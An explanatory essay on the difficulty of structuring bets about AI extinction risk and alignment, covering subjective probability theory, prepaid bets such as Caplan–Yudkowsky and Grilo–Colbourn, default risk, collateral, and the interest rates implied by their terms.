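# Why bets on AI doom and alignment difficulty are hard to structure

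## What a bet between experts is meant to show

In debates about artificial intelligence, doom usually means human extinction caused by AI, and researchers' estimates of its probability differ by several orders of magnitude. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects recent estimates. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, says 99.99%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, and in 2024 he put it below 0.01%. Most people who build or study these systems fall between the two. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers in which the median answer was 5% for something like human extinction. Years of argument have done little to close the gap, so each side now asks the other to stake something on its view.

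Most of these attempts involve the same few people. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. According to a New York Times reporter quoted in *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (Currier, 2025), Yudkowsky said at their first meeting that AI had a 99.5% chance of killing the reporter. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky and defended its thesis of literal extinction in an interview with Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment. Bryan Caplan, an economist with a long public record of winning bets, finds the worry fanciful. He has bet money against Yudkowsky and, in 2026, against Greg Colbourn, an investor who supports the campaign group PauseAI. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later worked at the US AI Safety Institute, and Richard Ngo, a researcher formerly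 at DeepMind and OpenAI, each debated Yudkowsky at length in 2021. Matthew Barnett, a forecaster of AI progress formerly at the research group Epoch AI, has asked what would make Yudkowsky admit a mistake.

### The case for staking money

Most warnings and reassurances about AI are too vague to score. The psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed the same problem in expert forecasts generally. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, gives the example of a pundit who says the economy of Ruritania may soon face a currency crisis, without defining a crisis or giving a date. Tetlock's remedy was to tie the forecast to an objective measure and a deadline, then wait. Two people who bet have to set both, since neither will risk money on a claim that the other can reinterpret later. For example, in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan first describes in ordinary prose his disagreement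 with Karnofsky, a philanthropist who has written widely on AI risk. Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy dramatically, while Caplan expects its effect to be slow, like electricity's. Caplan then dismisses his own description as "vague poetry" and prints the literal terms.

A stake also makes insincerity expensive. The economist Alex Tabarrok supplied the slogan in Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012), after the statistician Nate Silver had offered a critic a bet on that year's US presidential election and the public editor of The New York Times had objected. A pundit who exaggerates pays nothing for it in conversation, but at the betting table the exaggeration turns into bad odds. Tabarrok wanted to go further, in a passage that Mother Jones' *The New York Times Should Run a Betting Market* reproduces. The newspaper should bet part of Silver's salary at the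 odds his model implied, choose the side at random, and tell him which side only after the election. Silver would then have no financial reason to want either candidate to win, and in Tabarrok's view a strong reason to be accurate. (The second part needs Silver to dislike risk. A randomly chosen side breaks even on average at any odds; good odds only make the swings smaller.)

Caplan draws a harsher conclusion about people who abstain. In a 2016 Econlib post, he wrote that he used to think people who bet were fools and had come to think that people who don't are knaves. A reader answered that someone may hold a belief firmly and still dislike risk. That is true, and it is enough to make a refusal ambiguous. Caplan's fellow economist Tyler Cowen worried that a duty to bet would become a tax upon ideas. Caplan partly conceded this in a reply at Econlib, saying that the tax falls on people who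 think out loud and then refuse to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism. Criticizing that group is more defensible than criticizing everyone who declines a bet.

A public bet also leaves a record that is harder to forget selectively, because it has a date and a named loser. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster whom Harford describes, built a reputation by advertising the forecasts that had come true. Caplan argued at Econlib (2013) that bets are a very good way of finding out what people really think and who is right. In his "Bettor's Oath," he promises not to shame anyone who loses to him, because a loser has at least risked something. Caplan (2017) likewise wanted his wager with Yudkowsky to "bridge the gap and advance our knowledge."

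### From odds to probabilities

Suppose someone risks $1 to win $4 if an event happens, and gives the event probability *p*. On average they gain 4*p* and lose 1 − *p*, so their expected profit is

4*p* − (1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 1,

which is positive when *p* is above 1/5. The bet pays if the probability exceeds 20%. More generally, risking *a* to win *b* breaks even at a probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*). The person on the other side of the example risks $4 to win $1, and comes out ahead on average only if the probability is below 20%. Two people can therefore both like the same bet whenever its break-even point lies between their beliefs.

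By this arithmetic, the doom dispute should be very easy to bet on. If a pessimist who puts doom at 80% and an optimist who puts it at 1% each bet a dollar at even odds, the pessimist expects to gain 60 cents (0.80 − 0.20) and the optimist 98 cents (0.99 − 0.01). Both would expect to profit at any break-even probability strictly between 1% and 80%. Yet Caplan (2026) reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that after Yudkowsky took his terms, nobody else tried to for nine years, until Colbourn did.

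Even when a bet goes ahead, it doesn't reveal exactly how likely either person thinks the event is. Someone who accepts the four-to-one offer shows only that their probability is above 20%, since they would accept it whether that probability was 21% or 99%. Finding the exact number would require varying the odds until the person no longer cared which side they took.

That procedure is the classical account of what a degree of belief *is*. Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy arrived at it independently and at about the same time, as *The subjective theory* recounts. Ramsey (1931), in *Truth and probability*, a paper he wrote in 1926 and that appeared only after his death, argued that the odds a person will accept measure how strongly the person believes. De Finetti turned the measurement into a definition. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations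 of Probability* gives, your degree of belief in an event is *p* exactly when *p* is the price at which you would either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. (The four-to-one bet is a ticket that costs $1 and pays $5, hence 20 cents per dollar of payout.)

Such prices should behave like probabilities because someone whose prices don't can end up with a set of bets that is certain to lose money. For example, a racegoer might value a ticket on horse A at 30 cents and a ticket on horse B at 20 cents, but a ticket that pays if either wins at only 40. An opponent buys the combined ticket from the racegoer for 40 cents and sells them the two separate ones for 50. Whichever horse wins, the payouts cancel and the opponent keeps 10 cents. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

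The encyclopedia lists several known gaps in this account. People may refuse to bet, or name one price for buying a bet and another for selling it. They may bet to mislead others. The bet may also affect the outcome, as when someone who stakes a large sum on sleeping well tonight lies awake because of the bet.

Ramsey's method has a further requirement, which matters more here than the others. It starts from propositions that are "ethically neutral", meaning that the person doesn't care whether they are true, apart from any prize that depends on them. A coin toss is the usual example. If someone is indifferent between a prize on heads and the same prize on tails, they give heads a probability of one half. If the choice were between a prize on extinction and the same prize on survival, nearly everybody would choose survival, because they could then spend the prize. They would do so whether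 they put the chance of extinction at 5% or 95%, so their choice reveals nothing about the probability they give it.

### What an ordinary bet needs

Two people who bet on an election rely on five conditions they seldom have to think about, and all five are harder to meet in a bet on AI doom.

1. Both sides can collect if they win. A pessimist who wins a doom bet is dead, and so is the optimist who owes the money.
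2. Money is worth about the same whichever way the event goes. During the solar eclipse of August 1999 a man in Britain placed a bet, which the encyclopedia mentions, that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended.
3. The loser pays. If the optimist hands over money in advance, the optimist must then trust, for years, a person who expects never to have to return it; this is counterparty risk, the chance that the loser can't or won't pay.
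4. Both sides agree on the wording and on who decides. Some people mean extinction by doom and others, as Scribner notes, include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society.
5. The answer comes soon enough to matter. The optimist has to wait for the whole period to pass, and the pessimist's vindication, if it comes, arrives too late to change anyone's mind.

The first two troubles are specific to bets on doom, and the third comes from the obvious fix for the first, which is to pay the pessimist at the start. The fourth is common to many bets about the distant future, but its effect here is easy to underestimate. In 2023 Christiano put the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at roughly 50%, and the chance that AI would take over at only about 20%. An optimist who put the chance of doom at 30% would be more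 optimistic than Christiano if they bet on the first outcome, but more pessimistic if they bet on the second. People who draft bets use "operationalization" for turning a vague claim into an event that both sides know how to check, and "resolution" for deciding who won.

Harford drily calls the fifth, to "set a deadline and wait", "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is the death of all humans. Waiting also biases the record that bettors hope to leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* observe that a bet on an unverifiable event can't be used to elicit someone's probability for it. A bet on extinction can be verified only if humanity survives, because otherwise nobody will be left to check. Every settled bet on extinction that anyone reads about will therefore be one that the pessimist lost, whether the chance of doom had been one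 in a million or one in two.

### Three different things to bet on

People who say they want to bet about AI risk have had at least three questions in mind: whether doom will happen, when powerful AI will arrive, and how difficult alignment is. Powerful AI means roughly systems that can do most of the work that people do. Alignment means making a very capable AI reliably pursue what its makers intend.

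Two people can give the same probability of doom while disagreeing sharply about when powerful AI will arrive and how likely it is to cause doom. Suppose one person gives powerful AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2040, and doom a 90% chance of following at once if it does. Their probability of doom by 2040 through that route is 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%. Another person thinks powerful AI is 90% likely by 2040 and doom only 20% likely to follow, and also gets 18%. Because their totals match, they would have no bet to make with each other on doom by 2040.

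Expert forecasts show how much the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe can depend on the speed of progress alone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 about a catastrophe, directly due to AI, that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. That is far short of extinction, so the same experts' probabilities of doom should be no higher. The panel gave separate forecasts for two scenarios, one in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one in which it by then matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

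| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are the median expert's probabilities. A pessimist's and an optimist's probabilities for the whole century could differ by a factor of five just because one expects the case in the right-hand column and the other expects the case in the left.

Bets on the date of powerful AI avoid the worst of the five problems, because both parties may well be alive and solvent when the answer comes. In the Caplan–Karnofsky bet, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if AI has transformed the world economy by the end of 2044, with Caplan himself as the judge. Barnett's prediction market question, *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying*, concerns what happens afterwards. It is about whether Yudkowsky will admit he was wrong if advanced AI systems come to earn a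 larger share of world output than human workers do and some humans are still alive within the following 24 months. This at least takes the arrival of powerful AI as given. But the market price reflects how likely Yudkowsky is to concede, which is quite different from whether he should.

Alignment difficulty is the hardest of the three to bet on, because neither survival nor extinction would show how hard alignment was. Humanity might survive because alignment turned out to be easy, or because governments stopped the most dangerous projects in time. It might die out because nobody could control a powerful AI, or because somebody who could control it used it to kill. Caplan's wager with Yudkowsky has the same problem. Caplan doubts that AI will do anything dramatic soon, while Yudkowsky expects everyone to die shortly after the creation of AI smarter than humans, unless there are breakthroughs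 in safety. If no such AI exists when the bet falls due at the start of 2030, Caplan will win, but the result won't show how hard it is to align one.

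## Paying before the outcome: the Caplan–Yudkowsky bet and its successors

A prepaid bet avoids the problem that a pessimist who wins would be dead and unable to collect. The optimist pays at the start, and if the world survives to a set date, the pessimist pays back more than they received. Yudkowsky described a form of this in August 2007. Suppose one person expects the apocalypse in 2020 and another expects it in 2030. The person who expects 2030 pays the other X dollars a year until 2020. If the world still exists then, the person who expected 2020 pays 2X dollars a year until 2030. The post *Betting on bad futures* has a simpler version, in which the pessimist gets a single payment and returns it with interest and a penalty if the end doesn't come.

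Caplan thinks this mechanism makes betting on the end of the world easy. But it also makes the optimist a lender, which exposes them to counterparty risk.

### The 2017 contract

In January 2017, Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100 by PayPal, then published the full terms of their bet, which Yudkowsky had written, in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if nonaligned AI has not ended the world before midnight GMT at the start of 1 January 2030. The bet would take effect only if the $100 arrived before February 2017, and Yudkowsky could then spend it as he liked.

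Yudkowsky's debt is adjusted for inflation so that Caplan, if he wins, should get back twice what he put in, in real terms. If prices doubled over the bet's thirteen years, Yudkowsky would owe $400, since $200 would buy only what Caplan's $100 had bought in 2017 and leave him no real winnings. The adjustment follows the US consumer price index, but Yudkowsky allowed for the government retiring the index, modifying it, or letting it go "totally bogus" under the Trump administration. In that case the two would choose another index or ask a third party.

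The main test is whether biological humans are still running around on the surface of the Earth. If they are, Caplan wins, even if an AI has killed almost everyone and taken over the planet. Yudkowsky accepted losing in such cases in exchange for a test that needs no expert to apply.

Yudkowsky would not automatically win if Earth had no people left, since they might have chosen to leave or to copy their minds into computers. He therefore also required that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) outside human control be diverting the vast bulk of humanity's "cosmic resource endowment" to things of little humane value. An AGI is an AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, and the endowment is roughly everything in the universe that humanity and its descendants could one day use. Yudkowsky wrote that the endowment was what he actually cared about. If it is unclear whether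 AI has ended the world, a third party acceptable to both men decides, giving most weight to what has become of the endowment. They didn't name anyone in advance.

Another clause covers deliberate destruction. If a particular person controls an AGI, specifically wants to end the world with it and succeeds, Caplan wins. He doesn't win if someone builds an AGI and releases it because that seemed like a great idea. The distinction matters to Yudkowsky's argument, which is about AI that nobody can control, but it makes almost no financial difference. Caplan remarked that he would have accepted the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, since he couldn't collect in any of those cases.

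Yudkowsky also agreed not to refuse payment in 2030 by claiming that a hidden AI has already won and is deceiving everybody, or that human life is a computer simulation. If everyone seems to be alive and nobody definitely knows of anything like an AGI, the world counts as not ended.

The clause on heirs covers ordinary death. If Caplan dies, his heirs can claim the money. If Yudkowsky dies, his main heir must pay it, provided they have inherited more than $200 of value from him. If the debt ended when the debtor died, Yudkowsky's side of the bet would suit anyone who expected to die before 2030, whatever they thought about AI.

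The last clause required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world not to be destroyed and was trying to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning abilities." Yudkowsky explained the joke in a comment under Caplan's original post. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, having bet that the Go program AlphaGo would not beat the champion Lee Sedol and that Donald Trump would not win the presidency. Caplan had won all of his own bets, so Yudkowsky asked to bet him that the world would end. He added that the bet did not necessarily represent a strong view about the date, which limits what anyone can infer from it.

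In the same discussion, a reader posting as entirelyuseless reported an older bet with Yudkowsky. The reader paid $10 in 2008 and will receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a nonaligned superintelligent AI and the world is *not* destroyed. If nobody ever builds such an AI, Yudkowsky keeps the $10. The bet is therefore about what happens once a dangerous AI exists, not when one will arrive. But it has no stated end date, so the reader may never be paid or learn why not.

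### The bets that followed

The largest of the later bets is between Vasco Grilo and Greg Colbourn. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) puts the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year. Colbourn had told him that AGI was at most five years away and about 90% likely to cause doom. Grilo transferred €10,000 to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, and Colbourn took on a debt to him in return.

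Colbourn must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027. This condition is easy to check, but an accident that killed them all would cancel the debt even if the rest of the world were fine. The debt is in euros, but the inflation adjustment uses US prices. The payment is due in January 2028, whereas the 2017 contract sets no payment deadline. Grilo can take the money himself or direct it to an organization, and if he dies first, it goes to The Humane League, an animal charity. Colbourn would have preferred a five-year term but accepted a shorter one to get the first bet of its kind made.

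In March 2025 Colbourn made a similar arrangement with a donor who posts as bruce. According to *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers* (bruce, 2025), the donor gave $5,000 to PauseAI US, and Colbourn promised $7,500 in return, in two installments. Each is due only if more than a billion biological humans are alive at the time.

Caplan then paid Colbourn, whose name he spells Colburn, $250 in the first half of 2026. He says the terms are the same as Yudkowsky's, but they are much better for him because he now expects to double his money in less than four years instead of nearly thirteen. He argues that pessimists should also consider the new bet better for them, because AI has developed much faster since 2017 than most people expected.

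Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress, has bet on the arrival of AGI. He received $1,000 and owes $1,100, adjusted for inflation, if there is no AGI in 2030. Unlike the bets on extinction, this one has a named judge, Ramana Kumar, because it may not be obvious whether AGI has arrived.

| Optimist and pessimist | Paid at the start | Owed, before inflation | Condition for repayment | Due |
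|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky | $100 (2017) | $200 | Nonaligned AI has not ended the world | 1 January 2030 |
| Grilo and Colbourn | €10,000 to PauseAI (2024) | €20,000 | Colbourn or an heir is alive at the end of 2027 | January 2028 |
| bruce and Colbourn | $5,000 to PauseAI US (2025) | $3,125, then $4,375 | More than a billion humans are alive on each date | July 2026 and January 2028 |
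| Caplan and Colbourn | $250 (2026) | $500 | The world has not ended | 1 January 2030 |
| Another bettor and Kokotajlo | $1,000 | $1,100 | The judge finds no AGI | 2030 |

All five bets are still open in December 2026. The only payment due so far is the $3,125 that Colbourn promised bruce for July, and there seems to be no public report of whether he made it. So there is no track record yet for judging whether pessimists repay.

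### Why a pessimist might not pay

Nothing secures the $200 that Yudkowsky owes. Ted Sanders, commenting on Caplan's post, thought the bet's value depended mostly on whether both men, or their estates, would remember it in 2030 and bother to settle. That may well be right for $200 between two well-known writers, but with larger sums, the pessimist's beliefs threaten repayment more than forgetting does.

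A pessimist takes the money to spend it before the end, perhaps on a holiday or, like Colbourn, on a campaign. Either way, the money is gone by the due date, which is why iter.ca's *doom loans* treats nonpayment as a significant risk. The pessimist also has little reason to save separately for repayment. Someone who puts doom at 90% expects a dollar saved for the due date to be useless nine times out of ten and to go to the optimist otherwise. Another of Caplan's readers, Sam, made the related point that Yudkowsky's credit risk depends partly on how devoted he is to his thesis. A wider disagreement makes the bet more attractive to both sides, but it also means the pessimist plans less for repayment.

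Grilo worked out how much of this risk he could afford. He assumed that his investments would otherwise grow by 5% a year after inflation, as global stocks had done on average since 1900. Over the 3.67 years of the bet, that would turn €1 into

1.05^3.67 ≈ €1.20.

Colbourn has promised €2 for each €1, so Grilo comes out ahead of the stock market if he can expect to receive more than 60% (1.20/2) of what Colbourn owes. He guessed 90%, based on what he knew of Colbourn and private information Colbourn had given him.

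An optimist can accept less risk of default on a longer bet. At the same 5% return, €1 would grow to about €1.88 over the thirteen years of the Caplan–Yudkowsky bet, so an optimist with Grilo's alternatives would need a 94% chance of full repayment to match the stock market. (Caplan compared his bet with a loan at 5.5% interest after inflation, but didn't give a probability of default.) Pessimists who want longer terms, as Colbourn does, would have to offer more money or better security.

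A pessimist may also be willing to pay but unable to. Colbourn told Grilo's readers that he expected his investments to more than triple over the period if the world survived, and that one in ten of his start-up investments taking off, or cryptocurrency more than doubling again, would be enough. If his investments do badly, his debts still fall due. If he is wrong about AI doom, he will owe Grilo €20,000 and bruce $4,375 in January 2028, both before inflation, and every bet he adds will come due in the same circumstances.

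Colbourn's main answer is that he values his reputation more than the sums at stake. He said that only "an immoral sociopath" who didn't care about public disgrace would profit by planning not to pay. A reader whom Grilo addresses as Sasha was unconvinced. To someone who expects extinction within four years, a reputation damaged only until then would matter little compared with having more money now. A pessimist might also default for altruistic reasons. If Colbourn still believes in January 2028 that doom is close, he might think €20,000 would be much better spent on preventing it than on chickens.

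Colbourn replied that he put doom at perhaps 60%, and that burning shared resources for short-term gain was the attitude that had created the danger. Grilo had also considered the altruistic default. He expected the world in 2028 to look about as risky as it did in 2024, so Colbourn would be no more desperate than before. He trusted Colbourn partly because of this forecast. His argument would be much weaker if AI had advanced alarmingly by 2028 without killing anyone, which is roughly what a pessimist who was wrong only about the date would expect to see.

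Even if reputation is enough to secure these bets, it wouldn't secure many others. It works for people well known enough that strangers would notice if they defaulted, and for sums small enough that the damage to their reputation would hurt more than paying. Colbourn has offered to bet up to $250,000, and he accepts that he can't expect people to take his word that he would pay.

### Collateral and the house in Manchester

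The usual remedy for an untrustworthy borrower is collateral, property that the lender receives if the borrower doesn't pay. For a prepaid doom bet, good collateral defeats the purpose. Take a pessimist with €20,000 in savings who wants to give €10,000 to PauseAI, and ignore interest. They could do it in two ways:

- They give €10,000 of their own savings. If the world survives, they still have €10,000.
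- They take €10,000 from an optimist, give that away, and lock up their €20,000 as security. If the world survives, the optimist gets the €20,000 and they have nothing.

PauseAI gets the same amount in both cases, and anything left over won't matter if doom comes. The bet therefore leaves the pessimist €10,000 worse off if humanity survives and no better off if it doesn't. One of Grilo's readers put this objection to Colbourn after seeing Yudkowsky do so elsewhere. It applies to anyone who could have spent the collateral instead.

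Colbourn answered that he intended to keep about half of his wealth for the long term anyway, because he thought the world had about an even chance of surviving the next five years. Locking up money he didn't plan to spend would therefore cost him little. But he could still give away €10,000 of that money and keep the rest. The bet's advantage over a donation is publicity, which he says is a major part of his motive.

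The objection is weaker for property that a pessimist can't easily sell or borrow against. Colbourn owns a rental house in Manchester but can't get a bank loan on it because he has no stable income. Pledging it would let him use wealth he can't otherwise reach. There also seems to be demand for such bets. One of Grilo's readers said they would strongly consider betting between $1,000 and $10,000 if something like a building secured the debt, and another offered to go up to six figures.

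But Colbourn had heard, from someone who had consulted a lawyer, that a court would probably not enforce such a contract. The reasoning behind this thirdhand advice isn't public. The most familiar possible reason is that courts in many places have refused to enforce wagers. Britain has largely dropped that rule. Under the Gambling Act 2005, a contract is no longer unenforceable just because it relates to gambling. But a lender who takes a claim on a house faces other difficulties. Home lending is heavily regulated, so a private bettor might have to follow the formalities that protect homeowners, and a court might object to a loan whose balance doubles in a few years. Any bank that already holds a mortgage on the house gets paid first. In many places it is also hard for a private creditor to force a sale, so the optimist might have to wait until the pessimist chose to sell.

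The parties could avoid the word "bet" and sign an ordinary loan due on the same date. The loan wouldn't need a clause cancelling the debt if everyone dies, because nobody would be left to demand payment. The economist Scott Sumner made this point under Caplan's post when he asked whether he would have to pay back his mortgage if the world ended. An unconditional debt should be easier to enforce than a wager, but it would still have to satisfy the law on secured lending.

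Colbourn also considered escrow, in which a third party holds the money. Both sides then have to trust the holder, and the money sits idle for years. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that moves funds automatically, could replace the holder. Most bets would also need a way to tell the contract who had won, but this one could pay the optimist on the due date regardless, since the transfer would harm nobody if everyone was dead. However, Colbourn prefers to hold cryptocurrency, whose price can collapse. To guarantee €20,000 with an asset that might lose half its value, he would have to lock up €40,000. Even more money would then sit idle, though he would get back whatever the debt didn't use up.

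Long Bets, a website of the Long Now Foundation, removes the risk of default from ordinary long-term bets. Both sides pay in advance, the foundation holds the money, and the winner's chosen charity receives it. In a bet on AI doom, however, this arrangement gives the pessimist no money up front, and the pessimist's charity could not use a prize paid after doom.

### Donations and deeds

Grilo and bruce both paid PauseAI, a campaign group, instead of Colbourn himself. This changes how a default would feel to the optimist more than how likely it is. Grilo wrote that the bet felt basically like making a large donation, which he was used to doing and could justify to his family. He also thought Colbourn's altruistic motive made him more likely to pay. If Colbourn defaults, Grilo will have given €10,000 to a cause close to the ones he used to support, which is a milder loss than if Colbourn had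 spent the money on himself. That would not console an optimist who thinks PauseAI useless or harmful, the kind of opponent Colbourn most wants. Colbourn said he had hoped to bet against one of the "effective accelerationists," who want AI to advance as fast as possible, but Grilo was a fellow donor.

The arrangement with bruce is meant to solve the enforcement problem by replacing the bet, on paper, with a donation from one person and a separate promise from another to make a gift if enough people are alive. Tyrone-Jay Barugh supplied the template, and bruce published it because doubts about enforceability seemed to be holding back similar deals. The promise is made in a deed, a formal signed document. In English law and the systems descended from it, a deed can bind someone to a promise even if they receive nothing in return, whereas an informal promise of a gift usually isn't binding.

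A court might still treat the donation and the promise together as a wager or a loan. The template's publisher describes it as the most accessible option, but says it isn't the one most likely to stand up in court and doesn't guarantee enforcement. Suing over $4,375 could also easily cost more than that, so a deed protects large debts better than the small ones people have actually taken on.

Splitting the repayment may help more than the legal wording does. After Colbourn's first installment, bruce would have recovered $3,125 of the original $5,000, leaving $1,875 at risk. If Colbourn missed the July 2026 payment, bruce would have eighteen months' warning before the larger one was due. The drawback is that the pessimist has to find some of the money sooner, when by their own account they have better uses for it.

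Another variation in the same post fixes the debt as a number of shares in a stock index, such as the S&P 500, rather than in dollars. The optimist would then not miss out if AI made the stock market soar. But the pessimist's debt would grow by the same amount, which would make the promise to repay even harder to secure.

### Borrowing from a bank, or betting on something else

If a prepaid bet is a loan from an optimist, a pessimist could get the loan from a professional lender instead. A reader of Econlib (2012) argued that someone who expected the end of the world needed only debt with a long enough term, not special insurance. They could also sell everything they owned and aim to have nothing left when the world ended. Banks already know how to assess borrowers and pursue defaulters, and they don't care what a borrower believes about AI as long as the borrower can repay.

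That last condition raises the collateral problem again. Banks lend against wages or property, and a pessimist who has spent everything has only the wages. Colbourn, who had no steady income, could borrow only against his cryptocurrency. The rate was about 10% a year when he made his bet with Grilo, with no guarantee that it would stay there. He could also lose the collateral if the lending platform failed. An individual optimist who trusts him can offer better terms than a bank because they know something about him that a credit check doesn't cover. But this makes the bets depend on personal acquaintance, so strangers still face the collateral problem.

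Under a 2026 proposal, the bet would resolve on the agreed date, but payment would be due a year later. The pessimist could spend everything before the bet resolved and, if the world was still intact, work to earn the repayment. One critic asked how this differed from moving the whole bet back by a year. Under the proposal, the pessimist can start earning after learning that they were wrong, so they don't have to save for an outcome they consider unlikely. However, the proposal does nothing to make them pay, and the optimist has to wait a year longer. It also assumes that the loser can still earn a good wage, which might not be true when the debt comes due if AI has taken over much of the paid work without killing anyone.

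The most radical redesign, also from 2026, drops prepayment and has the two sides bet on laws that might prevent doom, such as a US moratorium on new data centers. The pessimist bets that the moratorium will pass. If it fails, they lose money they would have had little use for, since they expect to die soon. If it passes, they win money and have a better chance of living to spend it. Because the pessimist no longer needs the winnings before the outcome, both stakes can go to a neutral holder at the start, and neither side has to trust the other for a decade.

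This works as a contract, but it changes what the bet is about. An optimist who thinks AGI is nowhere near may have no opinion on whether Congress will restrict data centers, and a pessimist may be sure that it won't. Money may also be worth little to the pessimist if they win, either because the law is so good that they have no more campaigning to fund or because a safe AI later makes most goods nearly free. The holder keeps the stake until the vote, so the pessimist can't spend it on lobbying for the law. Their $100 also gives anyone who takes the other side of the bet a small incentive to help defeat the law.

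## What the odds of a prepaid bet reveal about belief

The odds of Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan mostly reveal an interest rate. Yudkowsky ends up $100 ahead if the world ends before 2030 and $100 behind, before inflation, if it doesn't. Accepting those even odds in an ordinary bet would show that he put the chance of doom above 50%, but here the two payments are thirteen years apart, and money normally earns a return in that time. He accepted a loan that he needn't repay if the world ends, and the same is true of every other loan, since nobody would be left to collect it.

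### The interest rate inside the bet

Suppose the optimist pays the pessimist a dollar now, and the pessimist owes *k* inflation-adjusted dollars in *T* years unless doom comes first. A dollar invested elsewhere at a real annual return of *r* would grow to (1 + *r*)^*T* in that time. Let *p* be the pessimist's probability of doom before the due date. The bet's value to the pessimist depends on what they do with the dollar.

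Suppose they save it. If the world survives, they have (1 + *r*)^*T* dollars and owe *k*. An optimist who wants to profit will have set *k* higher than that. If doom comes, the savings and the debt vanish together and neither matters. The pessimist's expected gain is therefore

(1 − *p*) × [(1 + *r*)^*T* − *k*],

which is negative for any *p* short of certainty, and zero at certainty. A pessimist who saves the money can't profit from being right, because the surplus falls due in exactly the case where money still has value. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, told anyone tempted to bet on doom that "it can't possibly be good for you" unless they planned to spend everything before they owed it back.

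Now suppose they do spend it. Comparing a dollar today with a dollar in *T* years takes an exchange rate. Assume that a pessimist who was sure of surviving would be indifferent between one dollar now and (1 + *r*)^*T* dollars on the due date, as people are when they have already saved as much as they want to at that return. Measured in due-date dollars, the bet then brings in (1 + *r*)^*T* and costs *k* with probability 1 − *p*. It pays when

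*p* > 1 − (1 + *r*)^*T* / *k*.

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, and this is the only case in which accepting the bet tells an observer something about *p*.

A pessimist who can borrow at *r* has a better option. If the world survives, they owe (1 + *r*)^*T* for each dollar borrowed from a bank, or *k* for each dollar taken from the optimist. If it doesn't, they repay nothing either way. The chance of survival multiplies both costs equally, so it cancels, and the pessimist should take the cheaper loan. A pessimist with savings doesn't need a bank, because they can spend a dollar of their own and give up the (1 + *r*)^*T* it would have become.

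For the 2017 bet, the two loans cost nearly the same. Doubling over thirteen years is a return of about 5.5% a year after inflation, and Caplan called the wager "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%." He thought rates that high were very unlikely, though vastly more likely than Yudkowsky's doomsday. Colbourn's debt to Grilo doubles in 3.67 years, a growth rate of about 21% a year. His debt to Caplan, which runs for three and a half to four years, grows at about 20% a year.

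The break-even probability for a pessimist who spends the money moves a great deal with the return they could have earned elsewhere:

| Real return available elsewhere | Break-even, doubling in 13 years (Yudkowsky) | Break-even, doubling in 3.67 years (Colbourn) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% |
| 10% | None: worth taking at any probability | 29% |

If the prepaid money earned 5% a year, the return Grilo assumed for global stocks, someone who put the probability of doom by 2030 at only 7% could have taken Yudkowsky's side of the 2017 bet and expected to gain. That probability is far below the 99.5% Yudkowsky has given in conversation, although his figure has no date. The bet is therefore consistent with his stated view and with much milder ones.

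Whether a bettor expects to gain or lose can depend on the return. Grilo calculated Colbourn's position without a return, as €10,000 for certain and a 50% chance of losing €20,000, which has an expected value of zero. He understood that Colbourn's median date for extinction was slightly after January 2028, and concluded that Colbourn expected to lose a little. With a 5% return, the same belief gives an expected gain of nearly 20 cents per euro.

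Kokotajlo's bet on AGI has the opposite defect from Colbourn's. He owes only a tenth more than he received, and money invested at 5% grows by that much in two years. His bet runs for much longer, so the terms would suit even somebody who thought AGI impossible.

This arithmetic also helps explain why nobody else took Caplan's terms for nine years. A pessimist with $100 in the stock market could sell the stock and spend the money, giving up about $189 in 2030, or take Caplan's $100 and owe $200. Avoiding the bet saves only about $11, but the stakes are small too, and a person who expects to gain nothing from a bet has no reason to take it. The lack of takers is therefore only weak evidence that pessimists are insincere.

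Raising the multiple doesn't solve the problem. Had Yudkowsky owed $1,000 for his $100, the break-even probability at a 5% return would have been 81%, and accepting would have looked like a bold statement. But a debt that grows tenfold in thirteen years costs 19.4% a year. Any pessimist with savings, or with access to credit below that rate, should refuse it however sure they are of doom. That leaves those who would spend the money at once, have no savings to spend instead, and can't get a loan. A reader of *Betting on bad futures* noted that believing in doom next year is already a reason not to lend someone money. An optimist should therefore be most reluctant to pay the pessimists whose acceptance would be most informative.

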